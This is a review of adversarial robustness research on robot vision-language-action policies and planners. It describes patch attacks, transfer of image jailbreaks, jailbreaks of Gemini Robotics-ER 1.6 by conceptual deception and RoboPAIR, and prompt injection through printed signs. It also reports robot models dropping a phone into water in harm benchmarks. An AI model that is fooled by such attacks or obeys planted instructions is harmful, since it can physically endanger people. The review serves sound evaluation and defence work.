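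Attacking a robot is harder than these percentages from images suggest. ADVEDM and the attack by Jia and colleagues both change pixels throughout the image, by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, so the attacker needs access to the digital camera feed. A patch leaves most of the view unchanged, and a printed patch must also still work when the camera captures it. Even mild filtering weakens the whole-image attacks. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood cut the average success of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5 to 60.5 per cent on a smaller set of 100 pairs.

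### Why misperception transfers and forced answers often do not

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) reported a much less favourable result for attackers in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They tried to make models answer harmful requests by optimising images to raise the probability of prepared answers. They used more than 40 open models, mainly from the Prismatic family, to which OpenVLA's ancestor belongs. Every image worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on another model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once did not improve transfer.

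The exceptions were near-copies. When two models had identical starting weights and overlapping training data, a jailbreak made on one raised the other's score for harmful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the original. Further training weakened this transfer. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had almost no effect on the same model after three passes. But jailbreaks made on eight near-copies together transferred strongly to a ninth in most cases.

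Pang and colleagues' patches survived the training that turned Prismatic into OpenVLA, although the earlier results on their own would suggest that attacks built on an ancestor should fail after so much further training. The main difference is the attacker's goal. A patch that disturbs perception succeeds if it moves the visual tokens away from the correct ones in almost any harmful direction, whereas a jailbreak has to push the model towards one kind of answer, which depends on exactly how its language model processes those tokens.

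Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show with a small example why the internal details matter. A network first computes a representation $\phi(x)$ of its input and then reads off an answer, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the readout $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The two give the same answer to every input, so any change to the input has the same effect on both. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation, the first answer changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. For the attack that is strongest on the first network, the ratio of the two effects is

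$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^{2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

if $Q$ is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions. With $H = 4{,}096$, the length of OpenVLA's visual tokens, the second network typically feels about 1.2 per cent of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that for a language model with a separately trained projector, an image behaves more like a vector inserted into the model's internal representation than like an ordinary input, so image jailbreaks may not transfer even if other input attacks do. They compared several vision-language models and found that no two had similar visual tokens after the projector. The jailbreaks did transfer when they bypassed the vision encoder and projector and optimised the inserted tokens directly.

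Their results also show why an ancestor can be an exception. They fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The internal representations of any two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models, and attacks on the representations transferred between versions. If OpenVLA has kept the projector of its ancestor, Prismatic, largely intact, a patch that disrupts Prismatic's visual tokens should disrupt OpenVLA's too, and one made for PaliGemma's unrelated token space should not. Pang and colleagues found this pattern. But the Llama versions had at most 800 steps of fine-tuning, far less than a VLA receives, so the similarity between a VLA and its ancestor still needs to be measured.

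The attack of Jia and colleagues targets a specific perception, the subject of a particular photograph, and still transfers. Encoders that learn from similar pictures and captions must classify roughly the same things as dogs, even if they represent dogs differently, so an image that resembles a dog to several encoders is likely to resemble one to another. There is no comparable reason to expect that a pixel pattern that bypasses one model's safety training will work on a model trained independently.

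Forced outputs can sometimes transfer as well. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule this out, and suggested that their images might have had so many adjustable pixels that each fitted one model too closely. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method, UltraBreak, restricts the search and rewards answers with the right meaning instead of exact wording, and the resulting images transferred to other models. The earlier failures therefore reflect the optimisation method as well as the models.

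Forcing a robot to make a chosen movement is equivalent to forcing a model to give a chosen answer. OpenVLA can output $256^7$ commands, about $7 \times 10^{16}$, and an attacker who wants a particular one must control how the victim turns visual tokens into numbers. If the attacker only wants the task to fail, a vast number of wrong commands will do. A public ancestor contains the visual processing but not the action head, so it is a reasonable surrogate for testing whether a closed robot might overlook an object or misjudge where it is, but a poor one for testing whether someone could steer the robot's arm along a chosen path.

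## Separating the attack's effect from the policy's own weakness

In tests by Pang and colleagues, a square of random noise alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 31 to 51 per cent. Researchers who compare a patched scene only with a clean one attribute all such failures to the attack.

When studies of open policies mislead, it is mainly because they count the policy's own weakness as part of the attack's effect, and the error grows when someone applies the result to a proprietary robot. If half of an attack's apparent effect comes from OpenVLA's fragility, a more robust commercial policy would not show that half, even if the patch transferred perfectly.

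### Five comparisons and what each rules out

| Condition | What is in view | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | The normal scene | The policy would have failed anyway |
| Blank patch | A plain grey square, same size and placement | The patch merely hid part of the scene |
| Random patch | A square of noise, same size and placement | Any busy, unfamiliar texture would do the same |
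| Picture of a robot arm | An ordinary image, with no optimisation | Anyone could get this effect with a photograph |
| Patch made for the wrong model | An optimised patch from an unrelated surrogate | Any optimised pattern would do the same |

Blank and random patches can reduce success by different amounts. For OpenVLA, Pang and colleagues found almost no difference between them (48.2 and 49.0 per cent success). UniVLA completed 74.4 per cent of its tasks with the blank grey patch and 67.6 per cent with the random noise patch, so about 7 points of the loss with the noise patch came from its texture rather than from the part of the scene it hid.

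A picture of an arm is harder for an attack to beat than noise. When Fu and colleagues made patches from real-world images, those using the eight older attack objectives all did slightly better than noise but worse than the picture. Their own patch beat the picture by 40 points, which is good evidence that optimising it had an effect.

They also chose the version of OpenVLA that failed least on clean scenes as their surrogate, so that the policy's own fragility would not inflate the result. The experiment still needed a control, because the picture of an arm alone made even this version fail two-thirds of its tasks.

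### Dividing the loss

With $s$ for the success rate in each condition, the loss splits into two parts:

$$s_{\text{none}} - s_{\text{patch}} = (s_{\text{none}} - s_{\text{random}}) + (s_{\text{random}} - s_{\text{patch}}).$$

The first part is the effect of a meaningless patch, which comes mostly from blocking the view. The second is the effect that can be attributed to the optimisation. The table shows both parts for the joint patches that Pang and colleagues made on each policy's ancestor model, using their means over the four LIBERO suites.

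| Policy | Total fall in points | Caused by a random patch | Left for the attack | Share of successes with noise that the attack removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 35.6 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 32% |
| UniVLA | 47.1 | 25.5 | 21.6 | 32% |
| π0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1% |

Noise alone would have caused more than half of each drop in success. The remaining drop is still substantial for OpenVLA and UniVLA, with a margin of error of about 3 points for each at 2,000 rollouts per condition. As the last column shows, the patch removed the same share of successes from both policies. UniVLA's loss looks larger because it had more successes to lose. For π0.5, the remaining drop is 1.0 ± 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

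The patch made on LLaVA did only 5.2 points more damage to OpenVLA than noise did, so about 10 of the 15.8 points of damage depended on making the patch on OpenVLA's own ancestor.

A researcher cannot take the random-patch figure from another study. Noise covering 5 per cent of the image lowered OpenVLA's score by 19.8 points in Pang and colleagues' tests and 6.3 in Fu and colleagues'. UniVLA's score fell by 25.5 and 1.8 points respectively. Pang and colleagues drew a new random position for each rollout, so the patch could land on the target or the gripper. They also used a single UniVLA model for all four suites, while Fu and colleagues used four. Subtracting Fu and colleagues' noise figure from the total fall Pang and colleagues reported for UniVLA would attribute 45 points to the attack, instead of the 22 obtained with Pang and colleagues' own noise figure.

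Some published controls may be borrowed from earlier papers. Lu, Yu and colleagues list success rates for OpenVLA, without a patch and with noise, that match to the decimal the failure rates Wang, Han and colleagues had already published for the same benchmark. Reusing a figure is harmless if the patch size, positions and policy are identical, but the paper should make that clear.

A defence can occasionally serve as a control for the part of the scene that a patch hides. On a real WidowX arm, Wang, Xu and Li had OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with an older patch designed to disturb the arm's direction of movement. They report no trials with a noise patch, but their defence makes the vision encoder disregard suspicious squares of the image while the patch still hides the same part of the table. With the defence on, the robot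 succeeded 16 times. Hiding the table therefore seems to account for about 3 of the lost successes and the pattern for about 11. This estimate is rough because the defence can also discard useful squares and 20 attempts is a small sample.

The same reasoning applies to their simulations. A UADA patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero, and the defence restored it to an average of 64 per cent, close to the normal 68, so nearly all of the damage came from the pattern. Controls rarely change the conclusion when the effect is this large, as it typically is when the attacker has the weights of the victim model or a closely related one. The conclusion depends on controls when an attack is transferred to another model family and the effect shrinks to a few percentage points.

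### A worked check on π0

Lu, Yu and colleagues' UPA-RFAS patches, when made from simulated images, lowered π0's success rate from 92 to 86 per cent, while the best older attack left it at 88.5. If the 400 rollouts per condition are independent, the 95 per cent margin on the difference between two rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400} + \frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{400}} \approx 0.043.$$

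The fall is thus 6 points, give or take 4.3, so it is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 2 points to 10. The lead over the best older attack is 2.5 points, give or take 4.6, which could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of that size four times out of five would take about 2,800 rollouts per condition. With patches made from real-world images, the lead is 5.5 points, give or take 4.8. The claim of improvement over earlier work is better supported there, although the range barely excludes zero.

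In the π0 results, the robot succeeded in 93.5 per cent of its attempts with one of the older patches, more than it did with no patch. This is a sign of how much chance affects the results.

The table of results for π0 also has no random-patch row. If a random patch lowered π0's score by 2 points, as it did π0.5's, the optimisation would account for only 4 points, give or take 4.5, which is too uncertain to show that it had any effect. The experiment shows that π0 did somewhat worse with a patch in view, but not that the patch's design was the reason.

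Each suite has only ten tasks, and a policy may nearly always succeed at one and nearly always fail at another. The formula's margin is therefore, if anything, too wide for claims about these 40 tasks, but too narrow for claims about tasks in general. It also leaves out variation between patches, since an optimisation started from different noise would produce a different patch.

### How open policies fail without an attacker

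LIBERO makes policies look more robust than they are. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks use the same instructions, objects and surroundings as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy can score well by replaying movements it has learned.

To test this, they built variants that change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, and checked that each variant could still be carried out. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 attempts per task. Success fell sharply when objects moved or the task changed. OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's units from its usual place, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. On the Goal suite with changed positions, π0.5 completed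 38 per cent of its tasks and the other two completed none.

Individual rollouts suggest why. When told to put the salad dressing in a basket, a policy reached for a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. When the researchers removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed where the bottle had stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement.

Users of this benchmark also need to allow for chance. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the official protocol uses 200 rollouts for each combination of suite and change. With that many rollouts, two success rates near 50 per cent must differ by about 10 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

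*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of change and more policies. It tested ten open policies while varying seven conditions one at a time, and then introduced a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. The table gives success rates from the one-at-a-time tests for three policies that recur in attack studies.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
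| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise and blur | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Some of the changes are large; the camera, for example, could move to twice its usual distance. Even so, new lighting lowered π0's score by about 15 points, more than twice the drop caused by the UPA-RFAS patch in the other study. OpenVLA completed 15.6 per cent of the tasks over the whole benchmark, π0 53.6 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6 per cent.

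These figures matter when an attack moves from a simulator to a laboratory, because a slightly different camera position or a brighter lamp can ruin OpenVLA's performance even without a patch. Researchers therefore need to measure the normal success rate at the same table as the attack, with the same camera and lamps, preferably alternating patched and unpatched attempts.

Disturbances also compound. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under single and paired changes, and the pairs left fewer successes than multiplying their separate effects would predict. If a dim room and a patch each preserve 80 per cent of successes, multiplying predicts 64 per cent with both, but the real figure may well be lower. A patch tested in an already difficult scene can therefore look stronger than it would in an easy one.

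Differences in the number of cameras can also confuse the comparison. Fei and colleagues found that, under changed viewpoints, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 59.7 per cent, compared with 16.8 per cent for a version without the wrist camera. When they blacked out the external view completely, three policies with wrist cameras still completed between 43 and 67 per cent of their tasks. If a patch in the external view harms OpenVLA more than OpenVLA-OFT, the second camera may fully explain the difference. Blacking out each view in turn is an easy way to learn how much a policy relies on it.

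Newer policies handle such changes better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus for its own model, 2.1 points more than for π0.5. However, one recent policy that *RoboSeed* (2026) tested without additional training still completed only 80.0 per cent of the altered LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.8 per cent of the standard ones.

### Searching for the worst ordinary scene

An attacker can also make a robot fail by deliberately rearranging ordinary objects, which falls between an accident and an optimised patch. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) measured this case with a design that separates the effect of deliberate choice from that of bad luck. It varied the rotation of important objects on the table (by up to 90 degrees either way), the position of a lamp, and the position of an everyday image, such as a barcode, on the tabletop. It did not alter the image's pixels.

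For each variation, they compared random settings with the worst settings a search could find. The search tries ten settings at a time, measures how far each pushes the robot's actions from the normal ones, and draws the next ten from around the most harmful. It runs for up to 50 rounds and needs no access to the policy's weights. OpenVLA normally failed 23.5 per cent of its tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT failed 4.7 per cent. The table shows their failure rates under the three variations.

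| Variation | OpenVLA, random | OpenVLA, worst found | OpenVLA-OFT, random | OpenVLA-OFT, worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated objects | 55.7% | 82.6% | 42.0% | 67.6% |
| Lamp position | 38.1% | 62.6% | 25.6% | 48.2% |
| Image on the table | 33.2% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 56.6% |

Random rotation alone added 32 points to OpenVLA's failure rate, and the search added another 27. Liu and colleagues call the increase from random settings inherent brittleness. Some of it may come from the task getting harder, because a rotated object can be harder to grip even for a robot that sees it perfectly.

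The paper's most striking figure, a 97.8 per cent failure rate on long tasks, can be divided in the same way. OpenVLA failed 46.3 per cent of those tasks normally and 76.8 per cent when objects were randomly rotated. Searching for the worst rotation added the remaining 21 points.

By contrast, the everyday image added about 10 points to OpenVLA's failure rate in a random position and 48 in the worst position found. Where an object lies can therefore matter far more than what is printed on it. If researchers in a patch study chose a damaging position for their patch but placed the noise at random, the comparison measures the effect of position as well as pattern. The noise control has to occupy exactly the same positions as the patch.

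### Memorised scenes and neglected instructions

A policy that has memorised its scenes can make an attack look stronger than it is. The policy has learned to act on images that closely resemble its training images, so a patch can make it fail simply by changing the image. The failure is then weak evidence that the patch disturbed the features the attacker targeted. Pang and colleagues, for example, attribute their strong results on the Spatial suite to the need to locate the object named in the instruction. But Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that OpenVLA often heads for a remembered place instead, so the patch may have broken the link between a familiar image and a familiar movement without affecting any search for the object.

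Memorisation can also hide a policy's weakness to an attack. If the bowl is always in the same place, a robot can pick it up even when a patch covers it. This may partly explain why π0.5's success rate falls only slightly on LIBERO, and if so, the result would poorly predict the attack's effect in a kitchen where the bowl moves. Repeating the attack with the objects shifted would help test this, provided that the policy still succeeds often enough in the shifted scene without the attack for a drop to be measurable.

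Attacks on instructions raise a similar problem. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on the Object suite barely changed. An attacker who edits the instruction there can change very little, and the policy appears resistant because it ignores the text. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. This would also help explain why the edited instructions in Wu and colleagues' *SABER* did most of their damage on the Goal suite.

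Not all policies ignore their instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's score by 50 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 16, so a study needs to measure this for the policy it attacks. For text attacks, the control is an empty instruction instead of a blank patch. A failed text attack is not evidence that the robot is secure if it does equally well without any text.

A policy that habitually reaches for the soup will reach for it under attack too, even if the attack has no effect. Researchers who report that an attack redirected the arm to a chosen object should therefore also report how often the arm went there without the attack.

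### Whether an accidental weakness is still a danger

Someone might argue that the distinction has no practical importance, because a person hit by a robot arm is hurt whether an optimised pattern or a badly placed lamp caused the movement. The evidence gives this argument considerable support. Robots that work side by side will have other arms in view every day. When Wang, Xu and Li added a second, ordinary-looking robot arm to the camera view, OpenVLA completed between 1 and 7 per cent of its tasks, depending on the suite, and π0 between 25 and 61 per cent. On average, the extra arm reduced π0's completion rate more than two of the three optimised patches did in the same tests.

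The reply is enough to defend any claim about whether a policy is fit to work near people. It is also enough to defend the claim that sabotage can be easy, since an attacker who can stop a robot with a sheet of paper doesn't need to compute gradients. But a claim about physical danger requires measurements of speed, force or collisions as well as task failures.

The reply does not support claims about the attack itself. If noise does as much damage as the patch, the researchers have not shown that their optimisation works, that it improves on an older method or that a weakness passed from an ancestor model to its descendant. They have also given no reason to expect the patch to affect a closed robot with a different, sturdier policy. They would have to show that the closed robot is fragile too, most directly by testing it with ordinary objects.

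The distinction also affects the remedy. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent and its success rate under changed viewpoints from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. More varied data is a sensible remedy for accidental weakness, but a new attack is needed to test whether it also stops a patch optimised against the retrained policy.

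### A checklist for reading an attack paper

- How often did the robot fail with no patch, on the same tasks and in the same physical set-up?
- Did the researchers test a blank and a random patch on every victim, at the same size and in the same positions as the optimised one?
- How many points separate the optimised patch from the random one, and what share of the remaining successes does that represent?
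- How many rollouts and how many separately optimised patches lie behind each figure, and is the difference larger than the margin of error?
- Would a photograph, or a patch made for an unrelated model, have done as much damage?
- Does the policy still work when the objects move, and does it stop working when the instruction is empty?
- Is the conclusion about the safety of this policy, or about an attack that is supposed to work on others?

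## Checking against closed models and commercial robots

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an attack developed on OpenVLA, Octo or π0 against Google's closed Gemini Robotics VLA. A preprint search that day found no attacks on this model at all, but it did not cover news sites or company pages and could have missed experiments announced there. Most of the evidence on closed systems concerns planning models that outsiders can query and robots that they can buy.

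### The missing transfer test

The gap exists partly because early patch methods need the victim's own weights and action format, which, as Pang and colleagues point out, rules out a closed system. Later methods avoid this, but in November 2026 Wang and colleagues again used OpenVLA and π0 to test a defence against these later methods. Another reason is that Google supplies its VLAs only to selected partners.

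The results on open policies give a prediction that a partner could check. Patches made on OpenVLA removed 72 per cent of normal successes from UniVLA, which shares an ancestor model with OpenVLA, and about 7 per cent from π0, which has a different ancestor. A closed policy that normally completes 90 per cent of its tasks would complete about 25 per cent with the patch if it reacted as UniVLA did, and about 84 per cent if it reacted as π0 did.

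The sample-size formula from the SO-101 example gives about 8 attempts per condition to detect the larger fall and about 450 to detect the smaller one, seen in π0. The formula is unreliable for a number as small as 8, so 20 would be safer. With 20 attempts per condition at two minutes each, a partner could compare a noise patch with an optimised one in under an hour and a half and learn whether the closed policy is as vulnerable as a close relative of OpenVLA. Detecting the smaller fall would take about 30 hours of robot time. Both falls include whatever damage a noise patch would have done, so the differences between the two patches are probably smaller and the tests would need to be somewhat longer.

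Since October 2026, outsiders have also been able to access closed policies without going through Google. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two hosted services besides the one from Physical Intelligence. The Dream API runs Dream-1, which predicts both future camera images and movements, on two-armed robots that are new to it. PokeBot's RoboAPI controls single-arm robots that are new to it. *LEASH* tests both services on a safety benchmark and presents this as the first evaluation of its kind, but the benchmark does not include adversarial patches. A laboratory with a suitable robot could test an OpenVLA patch on one of these policies, if the provider's terms allow it.

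### Harmful requests to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6

Outside researchers have scrutinized Google's planners more than its VLAs. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five closed models refuse harmful requests. It then tested jailbreaks on one of them, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, the predecessor of ER 2. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to accept a request it would otherwise refuse.

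The team drew the benchmark's 18 categories of harm from safety standards for industrial robots, Asimov's laws and reports of accidents. Some are physical, such as hitting a person, gripping too hard or crushing a hand. Others, including secret recording, theft and trespassing, matter because a robot can carry a camera into a private room.

For each category, the team wrote five pairs of one harmful and one benign goal, and for each pair they generated an image of a scene where both goals were possible. They added 100 images from each of five existing datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview write the goal pairs for them. In one of these scenes, the robot can either put a water bottle in a drawer or smash it against the counter. The complete set has 590 scenes.

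The pairs prevent a model from scoring well by refusing everything. If $S$ is the security rate, the share of harmful goals that the model refuses, and $U$ is the utility rate, the share of benign goals that it accepts, the combined score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2SU}{S+U}.$$

A model that refuses every request has $S = 1$ and $U = 0$, and its score is zero.

The table gives the security rates of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. The range from 65 to 99 per cent is for plain harmful requests, with no attack and no added defence. The other columns are averages over four attacks.

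| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Google's safety prompt | Attacks, RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 99% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| Robo2VLM | 99% | 81% | 95% | 83.5% |
| DROID | 97% | 83% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| RJB-Instructions (all 18 categories) | 96.1% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 65% |
| RoboVQA | 75% | 42% | 48% | 48.8% |
| RH20T | 65% | 39.8% | 51.5% | 45.8% |

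Utility without an attack or a defence was between 90.7 and 100 per cent, so the model's security did not come from refusing ordinary work. All five models had their lowest security rate on RH20T, a collection of manipulation tasks that involve a lot of contact. Some of the harmful goals written for those scenes may be harder to recognise as harmful.

Across all the datasets, the robot planner refused 88.4 per cent of plain harmful requests and the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash Preview refused 93.7 per cent. With 590 requests each, the difference is 5.3 points, give or take 3.2, so using the general model as a stand-in would have slightly overestimated how often the planner refuses. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98.3 per cent, but that comparison is less even because the team switched off extended reasoning in the Google models, and the planner might refuse more with it on.

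### Which jailbreaks beat a plain request

The average over four attacks does not show how vulnerable the planner was. Three of the attacks come from an earlier project, BadRobot. Conceptual deception describes a harmful act in terms that conceal the harm, and a contextual jailbreak places the request in an invented setting. Safety misalignment exploits systems that refuse in words but command the movement anyway. The fourth attack, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly in response to the target's answers.

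A plain harmful request is the natural control here, just as a noise patch is the control for an image attack. The table shows how often the undefended planner accepted the harmful goal.

| Dataset | Plain request | Conceptual deception | RoboPAIR | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicalAI-AV | 1% | 98% | 70% | 1% | 1% |
| Robo2VLM | 1% | 29% | 25% | 21% | 1% |
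| DROID | 3% | 37% | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| RJB-Instructions | 3.9% | 94.4% | 81.1% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| RoboVQA | 25% | 96% | 78% | 47% | 11% |
| RH20T | 35% | 99% | 69% | 43% | 30% |

On RH20T, the contextual jailbreak did 8 points better than simply asking, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 requests. Safety misalignment did worse than asking on two datasets. It had little to exploit because the planner could answer only with a word for yes or no. An attacker who can choose the method would use conceptual deception. The planner's security rate on driving scenes was 2 per cent against that attack, compared with an average of 57.5 per cent across all four attacks.

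Differences of a few points between the plain and attacked results are unreliable for another reason. With no defence, the planner accepted 100 per cent of Robo2VLM's benign goals in one experiment and 89 per cent in the other. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so some setting probably differed between the experiments. That difference can't explain the effects of conceptual deception and RoboPAIR, which are much too large.

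Neither defence did much against conceptual deception. Google's safety prompt tells the model that it is observing the real world and that its answers have real consequences. With the prompt in place, conceptual deception still succeeded every time on three of the six datasets. RoboGuard checks a proposed plan against safety rules and a map of the scene. Yeke and colleagues counted an attack on RoboGuard as successful only if the undefended planner had also accepted the same request, so the measured success rate could not rise when RoboGuard was added. They did not apply this rule to Google's prompt, and RoboPAIR's success on driving scenes rose from 70 to 82 per cent with the prompt in place. RoboGuard's advantage over the prompt on those scenes therefore comes partly from the scoring.

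No robot moved in these tests. The planner received one still image and an instruction to decide whether the request was malicious, which probably made harmful requests easier to spot than in ordinary use. If it answered yes, the attack counted as successful, whether or not the planner could have produced a workable plan or a VLA could have carried one out. The results therefore show how well ER 1.6 recognises harmful requests, not how often a robot running it would hurt someone.

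### Where open policies give the wrong forecast

Tests on an open VLA could not have predicted these refusal rates. Developers trained OpenVLA and π0 to turn instructions into movements, not to judge whether the instructions are acceptable. Such a policy may have no refusal for an attacker to overcome. If someone tells it to knock over a glass and it has the skill, it will probably try. Jones, Robey and colleagues designed their text attacks on OpenVLA to force a chosen movement, and the success of those attacks does not show whether the same strings would get a planner to approve a harmful plan.

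Conversely, refusal gives no protection against a patch that makes the robot miss its target, because the user's request in such an attack is harmless. A planner could refuse every harmful request in RoboJailBench and still pass "put the cup on the shelf" to a VLA that misjudges where the cup is.

Google's VLAs may differ from the open ones on this point. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a VLA that can write out its reasoning in words before it moves. In principle, this step could help the model detect a dangerous instruction or an odd object, but an attacker might also be able to corrupt the reasoning. Without access to the model, outsiders cannot tell whether the step does more to prevent attacks or to enable them.

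At least one paper directly compares open and closed models as planners. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026, also titled *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*) reports 5,670 trials with printed signs that carry instructions to the robot. The attacks succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 29.4 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 5.0 per cent against Qwen3-VL-32B, which has open weights. Testing only the open model would have underestimated the risk to the two closed ones by a factor of more than five.

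One open model is not enough to show a general difference between open and closed planners, but the result is a reason not to assume that testing on an open stand-in errs on the side of caution. The patch studies suggest that an attack usually does less damage when it is moved to an unrelated victim. A sign is not tuned to any model's weights, so there is no comparable reason to expect its effect to shrink.

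### Harm without an attacker

Closed models also make dangerous mistakes when no one is attacking them, and a study of attacks on them has to measure those mistakes. Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. They used it to test robot arms controlled by six closed general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

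| Kind of task | Example | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Put a phone into water | 29 | 3 |
| Safe request with a risky route | Carry a cup to a coaster beyond a laptop | 21 | 4 |
| Unexpected event | A cat jumps into the target basket | 15 | 2 |
| Planted instruction | A note asks the robot to put a power bank in water | 12 | 2 |
| Danger mentioned earlier | Hand over a pan that was on the heat | 15 | 2 |

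Only the planted instructions involve an outside attacker. The models' harm rates, meaning the share of runs that were harmful, ranged from 9.06 to 76.92 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also count potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. In another, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

The two ends of that range probably come from different settings, the lower from simulation and the higher from physical tests. The lower figure matches 25 harmful runs out of 276, which would be three runs of each simulated task. The higher figure cannot come from 276 runs, but it matches 10 out of 13, and there were 13 physical tasks. If the settings do differ, the range does not compare the safest and most dangerous models under the same conditions, and the higher figure is based on only 13 tasks.

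A jailbreak study on such a robot therefore needs ordinary runs of the same tasks on the physical arm as a control. Zhu and colleagues found that some models worked smoothly in simulation but became too cautious in similar real scenes when people were near the arm. A jailbreak could therefore succeed in simulation on a model that would have stopped in the laboratory.

### What Google tests itself

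Google can attack its models with full access to the weights, and it has automated some of this work. In its red-teaming procedure for the 1.5 generation, models both create the attacks and grade the responses. Automation lets the team try many more variations than people could write. It also makes the result depend on the grader. If a share $f$ of the responses is unsafe, and the grader catches a share $s$ of these but wrongly flags a share $a$ of the safe ones, the reported failure rate is

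$$r = sf + a(1-f).$$

Suppose 2 per cent of the responses are unsafe. If a grader catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones, the reported rate would be 6.5 per cent. Without the false alarms, it would be 1.6 per cent. An outsider who does not know $s$ and $a$ cannot calculate the true rate from the reported one, and cannot compare two makers whose graders differ.

Attack studies could copy practices from Google's ordinary evaluations. When the Gemini Robotics Team compare several models on real robots, they alternate between the models in the same work area, so that a change in lighting or a worn part affects all of them. The team ran more than 90 per cent of evaluation episodes in a simulator while developing Gemini Robotics 1.5. They report that the simulator ranked models in nearly the same order as real robots did, but that real tests were still necessary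 to determine a model's quality. A simulator can rank two models correctly while getting their failure rates wrong, so a correct ranking is enough to choose the better model but not to support a security claim, which depends on the failure rate itself.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) replaces the physics simulator with Veo, a model that generates video. The system takes the robot's current view and its next movements and generates what the cameras would see. Researchers can edit the starting image to add an unfamiliar object or a hazard, let the policy act in the generated video, and look for unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone. The team checked the system against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy and found that it predicted how the versions performed relative to one another.

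This approach suits hazards that a person could see, such as a hand near the gripper. It seems less suitable for adversarial patches, because their effect depends on fine patterns. A video generator may redraw the pattern slightly differently in each frame, so a patch that works in front of a real camera could fail in the simulation. A patch could also appear to work only in the simulation, because flaws in the generated images may affect the policy.

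Google DeepMind has published mostly comparative results for its 2026 models. In the ER 2 model card, the company reports that the planner complies with the rules against harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that it improved significantly at following safety instructions and monitoring people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat ER 1.6 and other leading models on two safety benchmarks, one for physical constraints and one for detecting people nearby. Parada introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when unsure.

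These benchmarks mainly measure whether the planner handles danger and uncertainty, and a planner can improve at that without resisting deliberate deception any better. Outsiders could test this with Google's permission, because Yeke and colleagues released their code and data. Running the plain requests on ER 2 would take 1,180 queries, and the four attacks another 2,360. At about a cent per query, the total would be roughly $35, not counting the queries that RoboPAIR needs to prepare its requests.

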